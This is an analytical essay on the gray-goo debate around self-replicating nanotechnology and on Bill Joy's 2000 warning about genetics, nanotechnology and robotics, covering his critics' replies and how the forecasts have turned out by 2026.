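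Scarce elements would also slow the copying. The parts that nanotechnologists had designed by 2000 were about 4 to 8 percent sulfur, but the human body, which Freitas used as a sample of living matter, is 0.2 percent sulfur. A replicator might need up to 41 times as long to collect enough sulfur. That would stretch two hours to three and a half days, although a designer could choose materials that are easier to find.

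The waste heat from all this construction was a much tighter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram, more than twice as much as burning a kilogram of fat. For the whole biomass, that comes to

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ joules per kg = 5 × 10²³ joules.

The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvin (8°C). At 285 kelvin, the surface radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, so replicators that warm the Earth by no more than 4°C can't release heat faster than that. Releasing 5 × 10²³ joules at 10¹⁶ watts takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice anything larger immediately.

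Replicators that worked faster would make the Earth hotter. Finishing in two hours at 100 MJ per kilogram would heat the surface to well over 2,000 kelvin. Wood catches fire at about 500 kelvin, so the replicators would burn their own food supply long before they finished. The table converts some of Freitas's results into everyday units. It gives the shortest possible time for the last round of copying, depending on how much heat the replicators release and how hot the Earth becomes.

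| Heat released per kg | Earth at 285 K (12°C) | Earth at 300 K (27°C) | Earth at 373 K (100°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

The bottom row uses a theoretical minimum from Drexler that no known design could reach. For the case of 100 MJ and 300 kelvin, Freitas gave a total of seven months. He roughly doubled the time for the last round because heat would also slow earlier rounds. He did not do this for the 20-month case, where doubling would give a total of more than three years.

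Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, people would detect gray goo early enough to stop it. He also thought it very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work. He still wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with exemptions for biology and computer simulations. He recommended that satellites monitor the Earth continuously for unexplained hot spots and that researchers start working on defences.

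### Objections from Finney and McCluskey

In May 2000, the American programmer Hal Finney posted a detailed criticism, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, to a mailing list. Finney (2000) praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the 20-month scenario made no sense. He argued that replicators would take that long only if they were trying to consume the whole biosphere without anyone noticing, and that people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature was.

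This is a little unfair to Freitas, who gave 20 months as one end of a range and said that faster goo would be easier to detect. Finney's objection about efficiency is more serious. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram was for machines whose designers were not trying to save energy, but anyone designing goo to escape detection would try very hard to save it. Plants already use only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ, seven months shrinks to about three weeks. Freitas had argued that early designs would probably be wasteful, especially if they had to digest many kinds of food. Finney replied that Freitas's reassurance would then apply only to the early years of the technology.

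Finney also objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. Freitas assumed that defenders would be highly capable and that attackers would be less efficient than grass. One of his proposed defences was a force of 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built the force.

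Peter McCluskey disputed the heat limit itself on another mailing list six days later. McCluskey (2000) argued that goo can kill living things without converting them. A replicator might turn 10 percent of the nearby biomass into copies and store the rest in a "stomach" to deal with later. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast for the same heat, which would cut 20 months to two months. McCluskey wanted Freitas to base the limit on the least energy needed to disable living matter. He also gave examples of threats that people detect early but still fail to contain, including AIDS, wildfires and military invasions.

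One of Freitas's own scenarios supports both critics on defence. He considered airborne replicators that would be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and would take their materials from the air and their energy from sunlight. They would be very difficult to build, but in theory a cloud of them could block out the Sun within two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would first detect the cloud about three and a half hours before total darkness. Freitas proposed to clear the air with robots carrying tiny nets, but a single sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. He hoped that better dust monitors would give an earlier warning, and noted that the replicators would stop multiplying exponentially once they began to shade one another.

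Freitas showed that wasteful replicators could not consume the biosphere in hours. But his claim that defenders would have enough time depends on how efficient the replicators are and how much they need to digest, and nobody knew either of these in 2000.

### Design rules in place of a ban

Drexler and his colleagues preferred to make replicators that could not run away. In February 1999, Drexler, Ralph Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules, which the Foresight Institute published and revised several times. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The version of June 2000 includes these rules:

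- No artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Replicators should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- Designers should build in an expiry date and make replicating systems traceable.
- A replicator that carries its own plans should carry them in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles them completely.

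The encryption rule is meant to prevent replicators from evolving. Inherited copying errors, like those in von Neumann's design, might gradually turn a harmless replicator into a dangerous one. If the plans are encrypted in the right way, a single wrong symbol makes them decode into nonsense, so the faulty copy can't build anything.

Merkle's broadcast architecture keeps the plans out of the replicator and in a central computer, which sends instructions to a large number of simple builders, for example as pressure waves in the surrounding fluid. Each builder carries out the current instruction and stores nothing. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where DNA in the nucleus sends out chemical messages and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to build proteins. A ribosome on its own cannot make another ribosome, and a builder that escapes from a factory stops working because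 it no longer receives instructions. The builders are also smaller and simpler, and an operator can switch all of them to a new product at once.

Part of the idea was older than nanotechnology. In 1980, a NASA study of self-copying factories on the Moon had suggested that people on Earth could control such a factory and supply the information it needed to copy itself. Ray Kurzweil later cited design rules of this kind in his reply to Joy.

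These measures work well against accidents but do little against someone who wants a dangerous replicator, since that person can leave them out. The Foresight group used the same problem to argue against a ban, writing that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. But those people could ignore the guidelines as well. The group therefore also had to claim that responsible developers, if free to work, would stay ahead and could build defences in time, which Finney and McCluskey had questioned.

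In 2004, Freitas and Merkle proposed a compromise in which governments would ban the most dangerous replicators outright and regulate the rest according to risk, as they already do with explosives, which range from highway flares to nuclear weapons. They argue against a wider ban by quoting the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who said that German missiles hit London "rather than the other way around" because of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets. The example is weak because the German missiles came from a military programme, and a ban on private experiments did not stop the British government from starting its own.

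### Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible

These precautions would matter only if someone could build an assembler, and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, argued that nobody could. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, and was a leading supporter of government spending on nanotechnology. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he answered "never" to the question of how soon the world would see Drexler's robots.

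Smalley gave two reasons, which appear in extracts that Finney (2001) posted. The first was that when a robot arm adds an atom to an object, the way the atom bonds depends on all the other atoms nearby, so the robot would need a separate arm for each of them. The fingers of those arms are made of atoms too, and they would not all fit in a space a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom would often stick to the finger carrying it, so the arm could not let go in the right place.

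Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. He accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. Drexler argued that an assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and ordinary chemical forces would then make them react. He noted that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without a separate finger to hold each atom.

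Smalley wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. Living things cannot make steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. If assemblers did not need water, Drexler would have to explain a whole area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that he was proposing a factory with no enzymes, living cells or "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots" inside it. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and holding them in exactly the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond in solution or by letting gases react on a surface. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He expected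 the list of reactions that a robot arm could perform reliably to be "very, very short".

Smalley's argument about fingers fails against the machine Drexler described. His argument about water is also too strong, because chemists grow diamond from hot gas without liquid. In June 2004 Drexler wrote to the magazine that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none would endorse his claim that controlled chemistry requires water (Foresight Institute, *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*). But growing diamond from gas that reacts all over a surface does not show that an arm can make a chosen reaction happen at a chosen point, millions of times in a row. Only experiments could show how long Smalley's list was, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since *Nanosystems*.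 Even if that is true, it does not show that anyone could build his design.

Freitas and Merkle observe that both of Smalley's original objections concern building with a mechanical arm, not self-replication. Bacteria copy themselves in water. Even if Smalley was completely right, he had ruled out only replicators made of materials such as diamond and metal.

The two men also disagreed about what the warning would do to research, though neither wanted to slow it down. Smalley feared that talk of gray goo would frighten the public away from nanotechnology and urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" stop it. Drexler thought the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to work faster. In a competitive world, he wrote, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

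### The British report of 2004

Gray goo had reached the newspapers by 2003. According to Physics World, there were "banner headlines" that year about robots devouring the planet, after the Prince of Wales spoke about nanotechnology. The British government had commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. At a workshop for the study, many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

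The final report, published in July 2004, concentrated on products companies were already making. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) explains that the report's main concern was nanoparticles, which might harm people or the environment in ways that larger pieces of the same material do not. The two academies wanted the law to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, which would require safety tests and labels. They also wanted to prohibit "free" nanoparticles, those not fixed inside another material, until scientists knew more. This call for restraint was narrow and temporary, and it had little to do with what Drexler had described.

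### Drexler's later position

A month before the British report, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that nobody needs a free-living replicator to get the benefits of molecular manufacturing. Their example, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, was a blacksmith, who can use one set of tools to make a second, though the tools do nothing by themselves. A "nanofactory" could make another nanofactory in the same way, and production could double again and again, but only while people supplied the instructions, materials and power.

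Such a factory would be a large machine made of many small ones, each with a single job. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) compared a part removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Drexler wrote that he should have described the technology this way much earlier. The public might then have pictured a box with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer. He also regretted the catchy name "grey goo", and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

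The journal's publisher announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). But in the paper, Drexler and Phoenix wrote that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators and that governments "can and should" prohibit anything resembling one. Drexler's new claim was that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, because nanofactories would be simpler and more efficient.

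The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation that studied the technology's risks, made a similar argument in a passage reprinted in Freitas (2006), *Molecular Manufacturing*. Gray goo would have to be a tiny machine that could move about, protect itself with a shell, carry and read its own plans, break down random chemicals, and build copies of itself from the results. A nanofactory needs only some of these abilities, so an accident in one could not produce goo. But the center did not think a lack of profit would stop everyone from making it. Many people write computer viruses and worms for no commercial purpose, and irresponsible hobbyists might one day do the same with goo.

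Drexler's argument therefore rules out the laboratory accident he had warned about in 1986, provided that manufacturers build the kind of nanofactories he described, but it does not rule out deliberate misuse. It also makes a ban on free-living replicators much easier to accept, because manufacturers would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Drexler now worried more about how people would choose to use nanofactories, particularly in a military competition. He and Phoenix expected weapons that do not replicate to be easier to build than goo and more likely to attract investment.

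### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Researchers have been able to position single atoms since 1989, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but they are very far from a machine that builds useful objects this way. In 2006 Jacobstein thought programmable molecular machines for manufacturing might take more than a decade to develop and mature. Seventeen years later, a Foresight Institute workshop (2023) was still choosing among basic designs. Its shortlist included a molecular 3D printer, building blocks that would snap together like Lego, and assembly with the fine-tipped microscopes that scientists use to move atoms.

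No one has built an assembler, so Smalley's "never" has held so far, although slow progress does not prove that he was right about the chemistry. Drexler's warning that assemblers could escape is also untested. Nobody knows whether developers would follow the Foresight rules once a dangerous replicator was within their reach, because following them has not yet required anyone to give anything up.

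## Bill Joy's argument that new technologies endanger humanity, 2000

Joy read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it cheering. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon, and he went back to writing software. Two conversations changed his mind. In autumn 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. In summer 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy wrote in Wired magazine in April 2000 that he then reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the long section on dangers.

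### Five premises

Joy's essay takes in his childhood, his career and his favourite books. Its argument comes down to five premises:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR, can all produce things that copy themselves.
2. GNR requires knowledge, with no need for rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups will be able to use it for mass destruction.
3. Companies are developing GNR for profit, whereas governments developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories.
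4. Complex systems surprise the people who make them.
5. Defences against GNR would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

He concluded that relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous research, was the only realistic course.

Self-copying is much more alarming if small groups can start it. Suppose a million people knew how to cause a plague, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would do it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent a year. If only ten governments had the ability, with the same individual odds, the chance would be about one in 100,000. Joy called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", but he gave no real case of it. His main example was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist whose family has been murdered takes revenge with a disease that kills selectively.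 Joy did not discuss how much skill and equipment such a person would need, although his second premise depends on it.

Joy had better evidence that complex systems behave in ways their makers don't expect. Overuse of antibiotics had produced resistant bacteria, and the insecticide DDT had produced resistant mosquitoes. After 20 years of trying, Joy still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted, and he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. This difficulty is also a reason to doubt that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would advance as soon as he expected. Engineers who struggle to make ordinary software work will find it much harder to build a machine that feeds and copies itself outdoors. Genetic engineers don't face this problem, because they start with organisms that already reproduce. Joy's argument is therefore strongest for biology, which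 he discussed less than robots or nanotechnology.

Joy's premise about defences has the least support. He compared them to President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a complete national shield was nonsense. Drexler had proposed a protective system of tiny machines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. That is a good reason to distrust Drexler's shield, but it doesn't apply to every defence. Vaccines and antivirus programs protect against things that copy themselves, and they are far less dangerous than the diseases and programs they stop.

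### Kaczynski, Moravec and the atomic bomb

Kurzweil had given Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a passage whose author, he learned on the next page, was Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He started handing the book to friends to watch their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage.

Kaczynski supposed that computers could do everything better than people. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complex for people to run. This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. People could not then turn the machines off, because they would be so dependent on them that doing so "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he thought, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work.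 A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, while a humane one might reduce the birth rate until most of humanity died out, or look after people and engineer them to be content, like domestic animals.

This argument describes steps that sensible people might take, and it does not depend on machines that copy themselves or want anything. When Joy consulted his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis found this reassuring, but Kaczynski thought people would lose control in the same gradual way.

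People can, however, depend on a machine without losing control of it. Many people in a large city would die without electricity, but engineers run the grid and governments regulate it. People lose control when nobody understands a system's decisions well enough to correct them in time, as Wiener had argued in 1960. Kaczynski also considered only rule by machines and rule by a tiny elite, leaving out control by a wider public through elections, laws or shared ownership.

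Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought economic competition could eliminate people. In a passage that Joy quotes, he compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and push prices up until people could not afford to live. He added that governments could support people very comfortably, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries. He still expected robots to replace humanity in the end, though according to CBS News this did not alarm him.

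Moravec's argument works only if robot industries buy resources for their own purposes. If people own the robots, the income goes to the owners, and the people in danger are those who own no robots. Moravec's example of natural selection among mammals doesn't help predict who will own them.

Joy used the Manhattan Project to show that scientists may keep working after their original reason has gone. The physicists had feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, should know that such weapons existed. Joy thought the work more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was close. He also wrote that the physicists went ahead after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion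 would set fire to the atmosphere. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk equals an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, later said he had been able to rule the danger out entirely.

The opportunity to prevent a nuclear arms race was brief. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy considered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) harder to justify than the wartime bomb, because GNR researchers had no enemy like Hitler and were driven by profit, habit and curiosity.

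### The odds of extinction

Joy wrote that the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, citing Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. He also wrote that Kurzweil saw "a better than even chance of making it through", but gave no source for this estimate.

Joy did not mention that Leslie was writing about the next 500 years. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes Leslie's estimate that humanity's chance of surviving five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". A 30 percent risk spread evenly over that time is about 7 percent per century, since 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70. The reviewer noted that Leslie chose not to combine the probabilities of the separate dangers, so his total was a personal judgement.

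Much of that judgement seems to have come from the "doomsday argument", a philosophical argument that Joy's endnote credits to Brandon Carter. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, recalled that he was at first inclined to put the risk at about 5 percent, but raised it to 40 percent because of this argument. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, starts from the fact that about a tenth of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people living today have a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it survives and spreads through the galaxy, they are among the very first humans, which would be surprising. Under the argument, this is evidence that humanity will not last long.

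Raising the probability of extinction from 5 to 40 percent changes the odds from 1:19 to 2:3. To justify that change under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, today's place in history would have to be nearly 13 times as likely if extinction is coming soon as if it is not. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. Even if it is valid, it provides no information about genetics, nanotechnology or robots. Joy's endnote quotes Leslie's own statement that the argument can only revise estimates people already have.

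Kurzweil's estimate is even less informative, because "better than even" could mean a 51 percent or a 99 percent chance of survival, and Joy did not say over what period.

Scientists can estimate some natural risks from past events. ScienceAlert reports that Jean-Marc Salotti put the odds of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about one in 300 million. Counts of craters on the Moon show how often large rocks hit it. Engineered plagues and intelligent machines have left no such record. Joy thought even a possible extinction was reason enough for caution, so his appeal does not depend on an exact figure. But without a reasonable estimate, it is hard to say how many cures and other benefits people should give up to reduce the risk.

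### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, director of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of "tunnel vision" because he predicted the future from technology alone. They thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They developed the argument at length in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001).

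They used the history of nuclear power as an example. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. In 1974, experts were still forecasting about 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Technical problems, cost, protests and regulation had limited construction.

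Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops. These had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but by 2001 Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and other companies faced boycotts. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

These examples weaken Joy's premise about commerce, because companies need customers, who can refuse to buy. Joy drew on the history of nuclear weapons, while his critics drew on that of nuclear power stations, which had to satisfy buyers, neighbours and regulators. If companies are developing GNR, as Joy said, power stations are the better comparison. But a terrorist or a secret weapons laboratory does not need public approval. Opposition to modified crops was also less effective than it looked in 2001, and farmers now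 plant several times as much land with them.

Brown and Duguid's second objection was that people can change the environment that a replicator needs. They admitted that organisms can spread out of control. A tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums was taking over parts of the sea floor off France and California, where it had no predators. But artificial replicators, they argued, would be fragile at first and would work only in carefully controlled surroundings. Joy had cited a short protein that helps to copy itself as a hint that self-replication might be hard to control. Brown and Duguid pointed out that Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who described it in Nature, was not sure whether it was important or "a mere curiosity".

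They also argued that a virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and that people can organise against it. Societies had limited disease with hand washing, sanitary codes and rules for reporting infections. Networks that spread a threat can also spread the remedy, as when users share fixes for a computer virus. This counters Joy's claim that every defence would be as dangerous as the threat.

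The objection is convincing for nanotechnology and robots, which would need people to supply parts and power for a long time, but it is weaker for disease. A virus that takes weeks to kill can infect many people first, and someone who designs one as a weapon may not care whether the virus survives afterwards. Covid-19 killed millions of people even though governments closed borders and schools, and companies developed vaccines within a year.

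Brown and Duguid hardly answered Joy's premise about small groups. They wrote that laboratories watch one another closely, which helps to prevent dangerous releases and to trace any that happen. Such scrutiny does little about someone who works alone. In a note they acknowledged that isolated people such as Kaczynski can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy argued that GNR would make such a person a threat to society as a whole, and Brown and Duguid gave no particular reason to doubt this.

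Brown and Duguid also compared Joy to the economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), who expected population to double every 25 years while food production rose by only a fixed amount. Over 200 years, or eight periods, population would multiply by 2⁸ = 256 and food by only 1 + 8 = 9. But world population had grown only about sixfold by 2000, and food production had kept up. Farming became much more productive, and families in industrial cities had fewer children. Brown and Duguid warned that exaggerated fears can also do harm. Malthus's forecast had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they worried that fear of new technology might make civil liberties seem expendable.

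Malthus and Joy both started from exponential growth, but their mistakes differed somewhat. Malthus was wrong because people had smaller families and found better ways to grow food. Bacteria and gray goo would not limit their own reproduction, so the outcome would depend on how people responded. People might have only weeks to stop a new disease, compared with the two centuries they had to escape the shortage Malthus predicted.

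Other critics found Joy's warning familiar. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by saying that the next generation of it was "really different" (Markoff, 2000). Past false alarms are a reason to examine each new one carefully, but they are weak evidence that extinction is impossible, because nobody would be left to count them if one of the predictions had come true.

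### How the forecasts turned out

Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely" within 20 years, or by 2020. He also expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable by about 2010. Neither happened. Brown and Duguid wrote in the first of their two replies that useful nanotechnology was "probably decades away", and so far they have been right. Pethokoukis notes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the nanotechnology industry now mostly makes materials such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings.

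Pethokoukis suggests that Joy's warning may have helped keep the US government's nanotechnology programme away from Drexler's ideas. If so, the forecast failed partly because people listened to it. Brown and Duguid had already written that warnings like Joy's can prevent the disasters they describe. But the technical difficulty is enough to explain the delay.

The plague Joy feared has not happened either. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have released an engineered disease designed to kill selectively.

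Joy's prediction about computing power was more accurate. He expected that by 2030 people would build large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This requires 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. A single cabinet of the processors that AI companies now buy by the thousand already does more than a million times as much arithmetic per second as a personal computer did in 2000, although it costs millions of dollars and so is not a personal computer. Chipmakers achieved this increase with smaller silicon transistors and many processors working together, not with the single-molecule circuits Joy expected.

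Joy thought this power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Moravec, whose book had alarmed Joy, was more cautious. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that a robotic world would arrive "in our lifetimes, if at all", and suggested that someone might one day prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor.

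Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. They expected robots' "inability to learn in any significant way" to keep common sense out of reach for a long time. This was too pessimistic even for 2000. Swinson and Bruemmer (2000), in *Expanding Frontiers of Humanoid Robotics*, reported that more and more roboticists were using neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, and reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Cog, a robot at MIT, had learned to use a hammer and play with a Slinky. Swinson and Bruemmer conceded that software lagged far behind the robots' bodies, and that many of the most agile robots still followed fixed programs.

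The methods that Swinson and Bruemmer described became the basis of modern AI. ChatGPT, a program that converses fluently on almost any subject, appeared in 2022. As of December 2026, AI models also write large computer programs and prove new mathematical theorems. Brown and Duguid's "long time" was therefore about two decades for language, and Joy was much closer than they were to the truth about machine intelligence. They had joked that artificial life would be no threat until it could do things such as enter a debate, take a class and summon a constitutional convention, and programs can already debate.

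Robot bodies have improved much more slowly. In *Robots*, Moravec predicted that robot vacuum cleaners able to map a home would arrive by 2010, and "universal" robots able to do most simple chores by 2020. The vacuum cleaners arrived roughly on time, but the universal robots did not. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg said in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots in 2026 can run a half marathon faster than a person but still cannot tie a shoe or chop vegetables. According to Allwork.Space, robots in China have begun to replace workers in a few jobs, such as delivering food in hotels, but have not spread widely beyond pilot projects.

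Brown and Duguid had also cited a vote at Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at MIT. Experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. A zero on that scale is not quite the same as a probability of zero. The question set no deadline, so events cannot yet prove the experts right or wrong. MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000) reported that at the same conference, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that people were "probably completely wrong" about how they would use robots in 20 years.

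In 2026, about 3,000 people at a robotics conference in China debated whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. Nautilus reports that 80 percent voted no before the debate and 90 percent afterwards. Goldberg attributed the change mainly to an argument that earlier inventions had not raised unemployment for long. The vote was only about humanoid robots, so it is weak evidence about computer-based work, where AI has advanced fastest.

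## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

Joy's remedy for the dangers of GNR was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, shared his fears but rejected this remedy.

### What Joy asked for

Joy accepted that open access to knowledge was a basic value, but he thought people had to reexamine it if unlimited research might kill everyone. He evidently did not want to close whole fields, since he wrote about giving up "certain GNR technologies" and thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. But he never listed the research he wanted to stop, so a laboratory director who agreed with the whole essay would not have known which projects to cancel.

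Joy argued that compliance with an agreement becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to tell apart from legitimate work. In 1945 the military uses of nuclear technology were fairly separate from the commercial ones, and instruments could pick up the radioactivity from a test. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such dividing line. A team developing a flu vaccine may grow the same virus with the same equipment as a team developing a weapon. Joy therefore wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, so he suggested new kinds of legal protection. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

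Joy suggested more specific ideas in interviews. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said society would have to restrict people's actions, the information itself or the tools. He suggested a secret patent, which would give a company rights over its work on a dangerous virus without publishing the details. He immediately doubted the idea because he could not see how anyone would enforce a patent that others could not read. According to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, Joy said at Harvard in May 2000 that the United States might have to amend its Constitution to distinguish speech from computer code that works as a weapon. But he did not propose a body to oversee technology.

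Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to have the courage to report violations "even at high personal cost", but he did not propose any law to protect whistleblowers. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already drafted an oath for scientists, engineers and executives. Doctors also risk losing their licence if they behave badly, but most programmers and biologists don't need a licence, so an oath would mainly bind people who already agreed with it.

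### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. As Joy explained it, the United States realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if nobody created them. Joy wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 put this policy into law, and he hoped they would lead to a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

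The American decision to give up biological weapons required a much smaller sacrifice than Joy's proposal. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and no industry depended on selling biological weapons to the public. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), by contrast, were expected to produce cures and large profits.

The 1972 convention is also a poor precedent because it does not limit research, which was the central part of Joy's proposal. Britain's original draft banned research and provided for inspections, according to the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely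 to accept inspectors on its territory. The American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

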